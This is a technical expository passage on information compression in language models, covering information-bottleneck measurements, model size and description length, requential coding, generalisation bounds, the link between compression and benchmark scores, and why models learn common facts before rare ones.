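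The same problem affects language models. In *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (2025), Nikolaou and colleagues proved that, under certain conditions, different texts never produce the same internal vectors. *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (2026) notes that GPT-2 meets these conditions, so its vectors determine the text exactly and the only difficulty is computing it. The design of transformers also makes erasure less likely, because each layer adds its result to the incoming vector instead of replacing it, as *What do your logits know?* (2026) explains. So when researchers say a language model discards a distinction, they can only mean that its vectors for the two cases are close together.

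### Measuring compression in a large model

The older binning method needs too much memory for a large language model, so Conklin and colleagues used the soft-entropy estimator, which Conklin had developed earlier and which needs less memory.

1. They ran the model on 10,000 samples from C4, a large collection of web text, with up to 512 tokens each, and took the vector of every token at every layer.
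2. They scaled each vector to length one. This keeps its direction and turns it into a point on a sphere.
3. They picked 100 random reference points on the same sphere and computed the cosine of the angle between each vector and each point.
4. They converted each vector's 100 cosines into positive shares that add up to one, giving nearer points larger shares. A temperature setting controls how strongly the nearest points dominate, and they adjusted it so that models with vectors of different lengths could be compared.
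5. They averaged the shares over all tokens and computed the entropy of the result, H(Z), which measures how widely the vectors spread. Dividing by log(100) puts it on a scale from zero to one. They then averaged over the layers.
6. They repeated the calculation for the vectors of one input at a time, such as every occurrence of "bank", to get H(Z|X = x).

The estimate is then

I(X;Z) = H(Z) − Σ P(x) H(Z|X = x).

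The direction of the vectors for "bank" carries a good deal of information about the token if they occupy a small region of their own, and none if they spread as widely as vectors in general. Grouping vectors by input in this way gives I(X;Z), and grouping them by the text that follows gives I(Y;Z). Conklin and colleagues use the ratio I(Y;Z)/I(X;Z) to measure how close a model is to optimal compression.

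Conklin and colleagues applied this to OLMo 2, a family of open models with released versions from many points in training. In the 7-billion-parameter model, information about both the input and the output rose at first. Around the time the log loss began to level off, information about the input started a slow decline that lasted for most of training, while information about the output held steady, so the ratio moved towards one. When they counted longer stretches of text instead of single tokens, both kinds of information declined, but the ratio came even closer to one.

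Common tokens dominate these figures because the formula weights each token by its frequency. Conklin and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis with every token weighted equally and still found the two phases, so the pattern is unlikely to come only from a few very frequent words. However, the estimator ignores vector length, which some research suggests mainly reflects word frequency.

The 32-billion-parameter model followed the same course as the 7-billion one. The 1-billion model completed the fitting phase, but its ratio then fluctuated and slowly got worse. SmolLM2, with 1.7 billion parameters, also did not compress much. Conklin and colleagues suggest that a model needs a certain size to compress data of a given complexity. But Pythia 1.4B, which trained on about 300 billion tokens compared with the small OLMo model's 4 trillion, showed both phases, so the amount of data seems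 to matter as well as the size. The choice of measure may matter too. *Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training* (2025) measured how many directions the vectors spread over, and found a late compression phase even in models with under a billion parameters.

### Short contexts and a loose bound

A language model's input is all the preceding text, but most long contexts occur only once, so there is nothing to average over. Conklin and colleagues used one to four tokens as the input and the same number of following tokens as the output. Most of the information they could measure concerned these few tokens. Information from the rest of the context, which might reveal a text's subject or the writer's dialect, is part of a remainder that the method cannot break down.

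The measurements also don't fully support the word "optimal". The ratio compares a model with the line I(Y;Z) = I(X;Z), which is an upper limit because a representation made only from X cannot contain more information about Y than about X. Conklin and colleagues acknowledge that the true bottleneck frontier can lie below this line. For example, the input could be a fair coin toss that the output matches 90% of the time. A representation that copies the input then allows the best possible prediction, but its ratio is only 0.53, and no representation of this input can exceed 0.64. Text is also unpredictable, so a ratio below one may be due to the language rather than a fault in the model.

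With short contexts, the line is not a strict limit. The vector for a token contains information from earlier tokens that the analysis leaves out of X, so it could in principle contain more information about the following text than about X. Some of the four-token estimates cross the line, which Conklin and colleagues attribute to sparse data. The ratio is still useful for comparing models on the same text, but it doesn't show that any of them has reached the best possible compression.

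### The link with benchmark scores

Conklin and colleagues compared 47 open models from six families on six benchmarks of reasoning, mathematics, scientific knowledge and instruction following. With single tokens as the context, the ratio had a rank correlation of 0.52 with the average score. Information about the input had a correlation of −0.38, so models that kept less information about individual tokens tended to do better. Information about the output had almost no correlation with the score (0.08).

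The paper's strongest correlation with benchmark scores, 0.76, is for preference information, which is how much information a model's vectors contain about whether people preferred or rejected an answer. This is not a measure of compression. The preference data often favour correct answers, so a model that represents correctness well would score highly on both this measure and the benchmarks. On instruction following, scores had a correlation of 0.39 with preference information but only 0.07 with the compression ratio.

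All of these results are correlations between finished models. Better training data could improve both the representations and the scores, and nobody has yet changed a model's compression while holding everything else fixed. Caution is also needed because *On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models* (2026) found that the vectors in the middle layers, where they are most compressed, reflected meaning poorly and were strongly influenced by the particular words used. Conklin and colleagues average over layers, which hides differences between them.

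### Typical and atypical members of a category

If models merge things that play similar roles, unusual members of a category might lose what makes them unusual. *From Tokens to Thoughts* (Shani, Soffer and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 40 models with classic psychology experiments from the 1970s, in which people rated how typical 1,049 items were of 34 categories. People considered an orange a typical fruit and a squash a much less typical one.

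Shani and colleagues grouped the models' vectors for these items and compared the groups with the human categories. On a scale where zero is chance and one is perfect agreement, the models averaged about 0.55 at their best layer. Size made little difference for English. BERT-large, an older model with 340 million parameters, scored 0.60, at least as high as models a hundred times larger.

The models did much worse on typicality. Shani and colleagues measured how close each item's vector was to the vector for its category, such as "robin" to "bird", and compared this with the human ratings. For Llama 3 70B, the correlations were about 0.15 in the input layer, and between −0.11 and 0.05 at the layer that grouped the items best. Word2Vec, an older method that gives each word one fixed vector, reached 0.35 to 0.44. So the vectors of large models show which category an item belongs to but very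 little about how typical it is. The models may still store typicality in a form that a simple distance between two vectors doesn't capture, so these results don't show that they have lost the atypical members or couldn't rank them if asked.

Shani and colleagues also conclude that models compress more aggressively than people do. They scored each grouping by adding its mutual information with the items to the spread of the vectors within each group, and the models' groups scored better than the human categories. But k-means, the algorithm that formed the models' groups, minimises that spread, and the spread was measured in the models' own vectors, so the comparison put the human categories at a disadvantage. Across 13 models, the score did not correlate significantly with results on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. Imel and Zaslavsky (2026), in *Evolution and Compression in LLMs*, found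 that human-like categories can emerge in language models through the same pressure for efficiency that shapes human ones, although some leading models produced simpler systems.

### Irrelevant is different from rare

An atypical item need not be a rare word, and a rare word need not be irrelevant. The mathematics of the bottleneck keeps these properties apart. The best representation assigns an input x to a code z with probability

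p(z|x) ∝ p(z) · 2^(−β D),

where D is the redundancy, in bits, from predicting what follows x with the predictions attached to z. The frequency of x does not appear in D. Two common inputs can share a code if the same things follow them, while a rare input with unusual continuations fits badly into any code built for others.

Frequency matters when we ask whether a rare input should have its own code. Suppose that it makes up a share ε of a group of inputs that have the same code. Separating it adds about ε(log₂(1/ε) + 1.44) bits to the rate and saves about εD bits of log loss. Separation is worthwhile roughly when

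D > (log₂(1/ε) + 1.44)/β.

The threshold is 11.4/β bits for an input that makes up a thousandth of its group and 21.4/β bits for one that makes up a millionth, so the second input, though a thousand times rarer, only has to make about twice as much difference to the prediction. When β is very large, the best representation keeps every useful distinction, however rare.

"Ouagad" is therefore worth keeping despite its rarity. "Whilst" is far more common, but the words that follow it are much the same as those that follow "while", so a network can give the two similar representations with little loss of predictive accuracy. The difference matters if the writer later has to choose between "colour" and "color". A model that merges the two words as inputs can still give "whilst" its correct 5% probability as an output.

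Ordinary training minimises log loss without penalising the rate, so nobody chooses a β. A network may lack a rare but useful distinction because it saw too few examples, or because learning more common patterns interfered with it. When Shani and colleagues translated their items into Spanish, German, Italian and Russian, the representations were more compressed than in English, especially in small models. They attribute this to the smaller amount of training text in those languages. Spanish words are relevant to predicting Spanish text, so if this explanation is right, the models lost information about them because training text was scarce.

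What counts as irrelevant depends on the target. In *I am, myself, a lossy compression*, Conklin points out that an MP3 of a dog whistle would probably lose the whole signal, because the format's designers made it for human ears. Conklin argues that training on human preferences changes a language model's target from the text that comes next to the responses people prefer. A dialect form that helped predict web text may be irrelevant to the new target, even if it was common in the corpus.

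## Whether larger models compress more efficiently

Larger language models usually encode text in fewer bits than smaller ones. They also take up more storage and need more computation, so whether they compress more efficiently depends on what one counts. The question can mean four things, and the answers differ:

- Does a larger model encode the same text in fewer bits? Nearly always, if it has had enough training data.
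- Does it still save bits when its own size counts as part of the compressed file? Only on very large amounts of text.
- When a large and a small model reach the same log loss, does the large one have the shorter description? It did in experiments with models of up to a billion parameters.
- Does a larger model achieve more with the same computation? Only up to a certain size, which depends on the computing budget.

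### Encoding the text

Delétang and colleagues compressed one gigabyte of English Wikipedia from 2006, the file used for Hutter's prize, with ordinary compressors and with language models. They trained small transformers on the first tenth of the file. They also tested two families of much larger models trained on general text, Meta's Llama 2 and Google DeepMind's Chinchilla. The table gives the compressed size as a percentage of the original.

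| Compressor | Text only | Text plus compressor |
|---|---|---|
| gzip | 32.3 | 32.3 |
| LZMA2 (used by 7-Zip) | 23.0 | 23.0 |
| Transformer, 200,000 parameters | 30.9 | 30.9 |
| Transformer, 3.2 million | 17.0 | 17.7 |
| Chinchilla, 1 billion | 11.3 | 211.3 |
| Llama 2, 7 billion | 8.9 | 1,408.9 |
| Chinchilla, 70 billion | 8.3 | 14,008.3 |

If only the compressed text is counted, the largest model compresses best. The comparison is slightly unfair in both directions. The language models had to encode the file in separate pieces of 2,048 bytes, and under that restriction gzip reduces the file to only 48.1% of its original size. But Chinchilla's training data included Wikipedia, so it may have contained much of the file.

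The large models also compressed kinds of data that they had hardly encountered in training. Chinchilla 70B reduced pieces of greyscale photographs to 48.0% of their size and recorded speech to 21.0%, while the specialised formats PNG and FLAC reduced them to 58.5% and 30.3%. The small transformers, trained only on Wikipedia, roughly doubled the size of the photographs. The one with 3.2 million parameters did worse on them than the one with 200,000, so extra size doesn't help with unfamiliar data if the training data are too narrow.

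Each further increase in model size saves fewer bits than the last. In *Information Capacity*, Yuan, Shao and Li (2025) measured 56 open models on a mixture of books, web pages, code and papers. In Alibaba's Qwen3 family, log loss fell from 3.59 bits per token with 0.6 billion parameters to 2.75 with 14 billion, so a model 23 times larger needed 23% fewer bits. The redundancy must have fallen by a larger percentage, because part of the loss is entropy, which no model can remove.

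### Counting the weights

The right-hand column of the table gives the length of a two-part code. Delétang and colleagues counted two bytes per parameter, so Llama 2 adds 14 gigabytes to the code for a one-gigabyte file. Ordinary compressors barely shrink the parameters; gzip reduced the weights of one small transformer only to 92% of their original size. The Hutter Prize record, about 11% including the decompression program, is better than any figure in that column.

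The weights are a fixed cost, so a large enough dataset can repay them. Llama 2 encodes text in 8.9% of its original size and gzip in 32.3%, a saving of 23.4% of the data. The 14 gigabytes pay for themselves when

0.234 × S = 14 GB, or S ≈ 60 GB,

if both rates hold for the larger dataset. Compared with LZMA2, the break-even point is about 100 gigabytes, and compared with the transformer of 3.2 million parameters it is about 170. These last figures could be too high, because a small model that trained only on Wikipedia would probably do worse on other text.

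Replacing a large model with an even larger one is much harder to justify. The 7-billion-parameter Chinchilla compresses the file to 10.2% of its original size, and the 70-billion-parameter version compresses it to 8.3%. The larger model's weights take up another 126 gigabytes, so saving an extra 1.9% of the original size reduces the combined size of the weights and compressed data only when the original data exceeds about 6.6 terabytes.

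For a given amount of text there is therefore a best model size. Delétang and colleagues found this when they encoded Wikipedia extracts of different lengths with transformers of different sizes: the total shrank at first as models grew, then rose again. If the encoded size of S bytes of text falls with the number of parameters N as a power law, the total in bytes is

2N + S(e + a/N^α),

where e, a and α are constants. It is smallest at N = (αaS/2)^(1/(1+α)). With α = 0.37, close to what researchers have fitted to language models, ten times as much text justifies a model about five times as large.

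Models can be stored in less than two bytes per parameter. Quantisation, which rounds each weight to a coarser scale, can reduce this to about four bits with little damage to performance. Llama 2 would then occupy 3.5 gigabytes and, with its own size included, would compress better than gzip once the text exceeded about 15 gigabytes. But the quantised size still counts every parameter, whether or not it stores anything learned. Measuring what a trained network has learned requires a code whose length doesn't depend on the parameter count.

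### Requential coding

A prequential code has this property, but it has to encode the exact training text, including the arbitrary choices that no model could learn to predict. *Requential Coding* (Qiu, Finzi and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by encoding a model that trains on text it has generated itself. This model is called the student, and a second model, the teacher, trains on real data and stays with the sender.

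1. Sender and receiver start with identical untrained students, the same training procedure and the same random seed.
2. The student generates a numbered series of candidate batches of text. The shared seed lets the receiver generate exactly the same series.
3. The sender compares the probabilities that teacher and student give to the candidates, and selects one. The selection rule ensures that, over many selections, the selected text is distributed as if the teacher had written it.
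4. The sender transmits only the number of the selected candidate.
5. The receiver regenerates that candidate. Both sides train their students on it, which leaves the students identical again, and the procedure returns to step 2.

After the last step, the receiver has the trained student without having received any weights, any real text or the teacher.

The earlier example of "whilst" shows how selection can teach the student. Suppose the student gives the word a probability of 1% and the teacher gives it 5%, and each candidate contains one choice between "whilst" and "while". In 1,000 candidates, the student writes "whilst" 10 times and "while" 990 times. If we keep every "whilst" candidate and a random 19% or so of the "while" candidates, we have 10 with "whilst" and 190 with "while", so "whilst" now makes up 5% of the choices in the selected text. Training on this text moves the student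 towards the teacher's probability.

The cost depends on how much the two models disagree. With an efficient selection rule, a message takes on average at most

KL + 2 log₂(1 + KL) + 5.21 bits, where KL = Σ T(x) log₂(T(x)/S(x)).

T and S are the probabilities that the teacher and the student give to a batch x. The terms after the first are negligible when a batch contains hundreds of thousands of tokens, so each step takes about KL bits. For "whilst", that is 0.06 bits per occurrence of the context. A prequential code, which records the word that actually came next, would take 0.346 bits. Once the student has learned the 5%, the prequential code still takes 0.286 bits each time, while the requential code takes almost none.

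Nobody sends models this way, because finding a suitable candidate takes about 2^KL attempts. A batch that takes 1,000 bits to encode would need more attempts than any computer could make. To find the code's length, Qiu and colleagues sample the student's training text directly from the teacher, which gives the same distribution, and add up the KL terms. This takes about 2.3 times as much computation as ordinary training. The total still counts as a description length, which only has to be the length of a valid code.

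### Larger models with shorter descriptions

Qiu and colleagues first trained models with 100 million parameters on two billion tokens of web text, individual characters or image pixels. The requential codes were shorter than four bits per parameter in all three cases. The prequential codes were longer than the uncompressed weights.

They then trained models of different sizes and recorded how many bits each needed to reach the smallest model's final loss. This number fell as the parameter count increased about a hundredfold, up to a billion parameters for web text. Larger models learn more from each token, so they reach a given loss after fewer selections.

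Ensembles, which average the predictions of several models, gave the same result. They had up to eight models with 77 million parameters each. All models in an ensemble trained on the same selected text and differed only in their random initial weights, which a seed can reproduce, so one series of messages described the whole ensemble. Larger ensembles needed fewer bits to match the final loss of a single model, despite having more parameters.

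A large model still contains more information than a small one at the end of training, because it goes on to reach a lower loss and its total code length keeps growing. But code length grows more slowly than model size. When Qiu and colleagues trained each model on 20 tokens per parameter, code length per parameter started near one bit and fell as a power law in model size, with the smallest models excluded.

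The comparison at equal loss also favours large models in one respect. Rebuilding a model from its requential code takes about as much computation as training it, so the larger models had more computation available for decoding. Qiu and colleagues think small models might compress further if larger models helped encode their training data. Each code length is only an upper limit on the length of the shortest description, so the experiments show that large models can have surprisingly short descriptions but can't rule out equally short ones for small models with the same loss.

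The code has two other limitations. It describes the student, which learned from the teacher's text and only approximates a model trained on the real data. It also never gets shorter during training, so if the student learns something and later forgets it, the bits used to teach it remain in the total. The code can therefore overstate how much information the final model holds.

The method can also compare datasets. After one pass through five billion tokens, models trained on text had longer codes than models trained on images, even though the images had higher entropy. This agrees with the earlier epiplexity measurements by the same research group.

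### What a short description guarantees

PAC-Bayes bounds turn a short description into a guarantee about new data (PAC stands for "probably approximately correct"). They extend the earlier counting argument for short predictors to models that don't fit their data perfectly. For a loss between 0 and Δ, and n independent training examples,

R(h) ≤ R̂(h) + Δ √[(L(h) ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / 2n]

holds with probability at least 1 − δ. R̂(h) is the average loss of the model h on its training examples, R(h) is its expected loss on new ones, and L(h) is the length of its code in bits.

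Text does not meet these conditions, because its tokens depend on one another and log loss has no upper limit. Finzi, Kapoor and colleagues (2025), in *Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better With Scale*, derived a version for language models. With losses in natural units, and leaving aside any damage from quantisation, it reads

R ≤ R̂ + C ln V + (Σ + √2)√C, where C = (L ln 2 + ln(k/δ)) / D.

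D is the number of training tokens, V is the vocabulary size, and Σ reflects how far the loss on individual tokens departs from its expected value under the model. The constant k comes from the proof and has little effect. The guarantee applies to a slightly modified model that gives every token some minimum probability.

With 20 training tokens per parameter, a vocabulary of 50,000 and Σ = 0.3, a code of four bits per parameter allows a gap of about 3.1 bits per token between training loss and expected loss. This guarantee is weak because the loss itself is around three bits. A code of one bit per parameter reduces the allowed gap to about one bit.

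Finzi and colleagues tested the bound on Pythia, a family of open models whose training data are public, with the weights quantised to four bits. The bound improved with size, but its largest term, C ln V, stayed the same because the bits per parameter and the tokens per parameter were fixed. They argued that the information in a model grows more slowly than its size, and estimated it from the area between the loss curve and the final loss. The estimate grew roughly as the square root of the number of parameters. It exceeded four bits per parameter for every Pythia model they tested, and they expected it to fall below that only at 20 to 30 billion parameters.

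That estimate is not the length of an actual code, so it could not support a rigorous guarantee. Requential coding produces a code that can, and it uses fewer than four bits per parameter in much smaller models. The resulting bound tightened as models grew, whether Qiu and colleagues increased the data in proportion to model size or kept it fixed at two billion tokens. For their largest character-level model, with 247 million parameters, the bound guaranteed a gap of at most 0.26 nats (0.38 bits) per character. If code length per parameter keeps falling as a power law, the guaranteed gap will eventually vanish, but nobody has measured this in models close to the size of current commercial ones.

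The guarantee applies only when the contexts in the training text stay the same and the next token is drawn again, so it doesn't directly cover new documents. Like the counting argument, it also limits only the average, so a model could satisfy any of these bounds and still get many rare patterns wrong.

Qiu and colleagues also used the bound to study repeated training on the same data. Over several passes through 100 million tokens, the training loss kept falling, but the code grew enough to outweigh the improvement. The bound was best after about one pass and then steadily worsened, as one would expect if the model was memorising its examples. But the bound is only an upper limit, so the real loss on new text could reach its minimum later.

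### Results per unit of computation

Training takes about 6ND operations, so with a fixed budget, a larger model has to train on less text. Researchers usually describe the resulting log loss with the formula

loss = E + A/N^α + B/D^β,

where E is the part that no model can remove and A, B, α and β are fitted constants. Enlarging the model reduces the second term but increases the third. Since α and β are about equal, the loss is lowest when model and data grow in the same proportion, at around 20 tokens per parameter. Four times the computation then pays for a model twice as large and twice as much text.

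Before DeepMind published this analysis in 2022, developers had mostly made their models too large for the amount of training data. *EfficientLLM* (2025) recounts how DeepMind tested the analysis by training Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. Chinchilla did better than DeepMind's earlier model Gopher, which had 280 billion parameters and was trained with about the same computation on only 300 billion tokens.

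The best model size for training isn't necessarily the best for use, because a developer pays for training once but pays to run the model every time someone uses it. Many developers therefore train smaller models for longer than the formula recommends. In Yuan and colleagues' measurements, the largest Qwen3 model used 23% fewer bits than the smallest but needed about 26 times as many operations per token.

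Yuan and colleagues propose an efficiency measure called information capacity. To calculate it, they subtract a constant from the bits a model saves per token, then divide the result by the logarithm of the operations per token. They report that models in the same family have nearly equal information capacity regardless of size, but they chose the constant to produce this result. Without it, the measure falls from about 1.01 for the smallest Qwen3 model to 0.89 for the largest. The measure still helps predict how well a larger model in the same family will compress. The loss of a Qwen model with 0.5 billion parameters predicted that of one with 72 billion to within 0.5%.

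A mixture-of-experts model stores all its parameters but uses only some of them for each token. One Qwen model of this kind has 14.3 billion parameters and uses 2.7 billion at a time. It needed 2.90 bits per token, slightly fewer than the 2.94 of an ordinary 14-billion-parameter model from the same generation, and used less than a fifth of the computation. It has no advantage, however, if the stored weights count towards the size of the compressed file.

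### Compression as a predictor of benchmark scores

Developers care about compression mainly because they expect a model that predicts text well to do other tasks well. In *Compression Represents Intelligence Linearly*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) tested this on 31 open models and 12 benchmarks of knowledge, programming and mathematics. They measured compression in bits per character, because models divide text into tokens differently, and used recent text that the models were unlikely to have seen.

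Average benchmark scores fell almost in a straight line as bits per character rose. The correlation was −0.93, and scores predicted from the fitted line were off by about three percentage points. This held across models with different designs and training data, whereas earlier studies had mostly compared versions of a single model.

How well compression predicted benchmark scores depended on the text being compressed. Huang and colleagues found that compression of web pages predicted knowledge scores and compression of code predicted programming scores, but the correlations were much weaker when they used code to predict knowledge or web pages to predict mathematics. They left the Qwen models out of the mathematics results because those models had apparently trained on benchmark questions and scored higher than their compression predicted.

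Later work has confirmed that compression and ability are related, but not that the relation is linear. Xuyang, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Is Compression Really Linear with Code Intelligence?*, found that a linear fit failed for newer programming models. They tested more programming languages and more kinds of task, after briefly training every model to answer in the required format. The logarithm of the score then had a correlation of −0.956 with bits per character. On this curve, each equal reduction in bits per character multiplies the score by the same factor, so the gains in percentage points get larger as models improve. They report an average error of 0.057 for this fit and 0.115 for a straight line. These errors don't show which fit is better, because the first is in the logarithm of the score and the second is in the score itself.

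A logarithmic curve can't hold indefinitely either, because no score can exceed 100%. Huang and colleagues already saw a weaker relation on HellaSwag, a test of choosing sensible endings for short passages, where most models scored above 80%.

Both studies concern models before post-training, the stage in which developers teach them to follow instructions and reason through problems. Yuan and colleagues found that post-training, though meant to make models more useful, makes them worse at compressing ordinary text, especially when it uses newer methods. A post-trained model's log loss on web text is therefore a poor guide to what it can do.

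Compression is also less reliable for judging models shrunk after training, by quantising weights or removing some of them. Studies of these models use perplexity, which is 2 raised to the log loss in bits. *Predicting LLM Compression Degradation from Spectral Statistics* (2026) reports correlations between perplexity and accuracy that range from 0.77 on HellaSwag to 0.20 on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions. Accuracy on such tests depends only on which answer gets the highest probability. If shrinking halves the probabilities of both the right and the wrong answer, each takes one more bit to encode, but the model still chooses the same answer. A small change in probability can also reverse the choice while hardly affecting perplexity.

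A single average can also hide damage to one ability. *Damage Predicts Recovery* (2026) compared models shrunk by different methods on financial tasks. The methods' perplexity ranking matched their ranking on text classification, but not on questions with numerical answers. Models quantised with GPTQ had better perplexity than those quantised with AWQ, but did worse on the numerical questions.

The same difficulty arises with rare words. *Saying, Not Knowing* (2026) tested nine small models quantised to about two bits per weight. The more a model's perplexity had risen, the more of its ability to define rare words it had lost, with a rank correlation of 0.96. But there was no particular perplexity at which models lost this ability, and two models with the same perplexity could differ in how many rare words they could still define.

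## Why common patterns are stored before rare ones

A language model with limited capacity cannot store everything that would help it predict its corpus. What it actually stores depends on how training goes, but an ideal learner dividing a fixed number of bits to minimize the log loss would store common patterns first and leave out some rare ones.

### The break-even rule

Storing a pattern shortens a two-part code when

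occurrences × bits saved per occurrence > bits needed to store it.

In the earlier example, correcting the probability of "whilst" took about 330 occurrences to save as many bits as it used. Facts usually need far fewer. Suppose a person's birthplace is one of 1,024 equally likely towns. Storing it takes ten bits, plus a few to connect it with the person's name, and saves ten bits every time a text mentions it. After two or three mentions, it has saved more bits than it took to store.

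A two-part code can have a model of any size, so a larger corpus justifies a larger model. A network's capacity, however, is fixed before training starts, so bits used to store one pattern aren't available for another. Suppose there is room for only one of two patterns that each take 20 bits to store. The common pattern saves 600 bits over the whole corpus and the rare one saves 60. The rare pattern would save three times the bits needed to store it, but storing the common one saves more. A corpus ten times as large raises the savings to 6,000 and 600 bits and doesn't change the choice. Whether to store a pattern therefore depends on its share of the text when capacity is fixed, rather than on the number of times it occurs, as it would if the model could be any size.

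### Syntax first, then facts

Applying this to language requires a description of how often different patterns occur. In the Syntax-Knowledge model of Pan and colleagues, every sentence is a fact put into words. The syntax, which is the set of rules for putting facts into words, has a fixed number of parameters however much text there is, while the supply of facts is unlimited.

The facts come from a Pitman-Yor process, a standard statistical recipe for data in which a few items are very common and new ones keep turning up. After n sentences that mention K different facts, the next sentence repeats a fact that has already occurred N_k times with probability

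(N_k − α)/(n + β),

and introduces a new fact with probability

(β + αK)/(n + β).

The constant α lies between 0 and 1, and a higher value makes new facts more frequent. For example, if α is 0.7, β is 1, and 1,000 sentences have mentioned 125 different facts, the next sentence has an 8.8% chance of introducing a new fact. It has a 9.9% chance of repeating a given fact that has occurred 100 times, and a 0.03% chance of repeating a given fact that has occurred once. Common facts therefore tend to stay common. In the long run, the frequency of the i-th most common fact falls roughly as 1/i^(1/α), a steeper version of Zipf's law.

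Pan and colleagues first consider a learner with unlimited capacity but only N sentences to learn from. Apart from logarithmic factors, they prove that the best achievable redundancy per sentence is at most of the order of

d_knw/N^(1−α) + n_s d_syn/N.

Here d_knw is the number of parameters that describe one fact, and n_s d_syn is the total number that describe the syntax. Learning the syntax takes a roughly fixed number of bits, so the bits per sentence fall roughly as 1/N over N sentences. The number of different facts grows as N^α, so the bits per sentence needed to learn them fall only as N^α/N. With α = 0.7, ten times as much text divides the syntax term by ten but only halves the term for facts.

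Their training runs showed the same order. In the first steps, the loss fell for facts of every frequency, which they interpret as the model learning syntax. After that, it fell sooner for common facts than for rare ones.

### Dividing a fixed budget

The opposite case is a learner that knows the whole distribution of facts but has only C bits in which to store it. Pan and colleagues leave syntax out here, because models learn it so much faster. Let p_i be the frequency of fact i, m_i the number of bits the learner spends on it, and D_i(m_i) the redundancy that remains each time the fact comes up. The learner has to

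minimise Σ p_i D_i(m_i), subject to Σ m_i ≤ C and m_i ≥ 0.

The solution depends on how quickly extra bits reduce the redundancy. Pan and colleagues assume the redundancy falls exponentially, by analogy with a classical result for normally distributed quantities, where each extra bit divides the squared error by four. In the simplest version, each extra bit halves the redundancy, so D_i(m_i) = a · 2^(−m_i).

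One more bit spent on fact i then saves an amount proportional to p_i · 2^(−m_i). If this saving were larger for one fact than for another that also has bits, the learner could lower the loss by moving a little capacity from one to the other. At the best allocation, therefore, every fact that has any bits satisfies

p_i · a · 2^(−m_i) = θ,

with the same θ for all of them. Solving for the number of bits gives

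m_i = log₂(a p_i/θ) if p_i > θ/a, and m_i = 0 otherwise.

The budget determines θ, since the m_i must add up to C. A fact with a frequency below θ/a gets no bits, because its first bit would save less than the same bit saves elsewhere. Above this threshold, a fact twice as common as another gets exactly one more bit.

In an example with four facts, the frequencies are 8/15, 4/15, 2/15 and 1/15, and a = 1. The first bit goes to the most common fact and halves its redundancy, which lowers the average redundancy by 4/15. The next largest reduction is 2/15, which comes from either a second bit for the same fact or a first bit for the second most common fact. A learner with three bits makes both of these reductions. The table lists the facts from the most common to the rarest.

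| Budget | Bits for each fact | Redundancy each time the fact occurs | Average redundancy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 bits | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 1, 1, 1, 1 | 1 |
| 3 bits | 2, 1, 0, 0 | 1/4, 1/2, 1, 1 | 7/15 ≈ 0.47 |
| 6 bits | 3, 2, 1, 0 | 1/8, 1/4, 1/2, 1 | 4/15 ≈ 0.27 |
| 10 bits | 4, 3, 2, 1 | 1/16, 1/8, 1/4, 1/2 | 2/15 ≈ 0.13 |

With ten bits, each of the four facts adds 1/30 to the average. But the rarest fact's redundancy per occurrence is eight times that of the most common one. Bits beyond ten reduce both redundancies without changing this ratio, because the four facts share those bits equally.

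This division is best only if people ask about each fact in proportion to how often it occurs in the corpus. In that case, splitting the ten bits evenly would raise the average redundancy from 0.13 to 0.18. If people asked about all four facts equally often, the even split would be better, with an average of 0.18 compared with 0.23.

Pan and colleagues show that if there are infinitely many facts and their frequencies follow the power law, the number of facts that get any bits grows in proportion to the capacity C. The threshold frequency falls as C^(−1/α), and the total redundancy falls as C^(1−1/α). By comparing the loss curves of models trained on web text and on artificial data, they estimate that 1/α is between 1.35 and 1.5 for real text. Doubling the capacity would then lower the threshold frequency by a factor of 2.5 to 2.8 but reduce the redundancy by only 22% to 29%. If 1/α is 1.4,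 about 70% of the remaining redundancy comes from facts that have no bits. Any given fact would still get bits at a large enough capacity, because the threshold keeps falling as capacity grows.

### Invented people

Pan and colleagues tested the theory on biographies of 400,000 invented people, which let them control exactly how often each fact occurred. Every person had six attributes, such as a date of birth, a university and an employer, and each attribute could appear in any of 50 sentence templates. Some people appeared far more often than others, following a power law. The researchers trained models with 3.4 million to 253 million parameters for four passes through the data.

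The researchers divided the facts into four groups by frequency. The smallest models reduced their loss only on the most common group. As model size increased, loss fell on the rarer groups one after another, as the theory predicts. A model with 7.2 million parameters consistently gave wrong answers about facts that occurred fewer than 508 times, no matter how many times it went through the data. *Hallucination is a Consequence of Space-Optimality* (2026), a paper on the same competition for capacity, reports that even the largest model was right only about 40% of the time about people who appeared four times.

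When all the invented people instead appeared equally often, accuracy stayed near zero on almost every attribute until the models reached a critical size, then rose quickly on several attributes at once. The exception was the city where a person's employer was based. Even the smallest models got it right about 7% of the time, because they gave everyone the most common answer, New York, which was correct in 7% of cases. Pan and colleagues suggest that uneven frequencies help a small model by indicating which facts to learn first.

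### Abrupt thresholds in mixed data

Developers usually combine a lot of ordinary web text with smaller collections that contain many facts, such as Wikipedia. In *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition*, Gu, Lyu and colleagues (2025) studied what models learn from the smaller collections. They mixed invented biographies, all equally frequent, with educational web pages and varied the biographies' share of the mixture, r.

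A model with 70 million parameters, trained on text that included 320,000 biographies, learned almost nothing about them when they made up 25% of the text or less. Its accuracy improved steadily only above 30%. A model with 410 million parameters, trained on text that included 1.28 million biographies, got almost no answers right when they made up 30% of the text and 80% right when they made up 40%.

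Longer training barely helped below the threshold. With the biographies at 20% of the mixture, Gu and colleagues trained the smaller model until it had seen each biography about 3,000 times, and its accuracy was still near zero. If capacity were unlimited, storing a fact that occurs 3,000 times would save many times more bits than it uses. But longer training also adds more web text, so the biographies' share of the mixture, r, stays the same. As r fell, the number of steps needed to reach a given accuracy grew in proportion to 1/r at first and then exponentially or faster. The experiments therefore can't show whether a model would never learn some facts or would just learn them far too slowly to matter.

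Gu and colleagues explain the threshold by comparing what one more bit of capacity saves in each kind of text. They assume that a bit stored about a biography saves one bit each time the fact occurs, until the fact is complete. If each fact has frequency p within the biographies, the bit lowers the average loss by rp. For web text, they assume that the loss falls with capacity M as A/M^γ, so each additional bit saves less than the one before. The two savings are equal when

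(1 − r) · Aγ/M^(γ+1) = rp.

Below this capacity, each bit improves compression more when the model uses it for web text than for biographies. Above it, all the biographies become worth storing at once because they are equally common, and further capacity goes to them until they are fully stored. A model can therefore learn none of the biographies even if it has enough capacity to hold them all.

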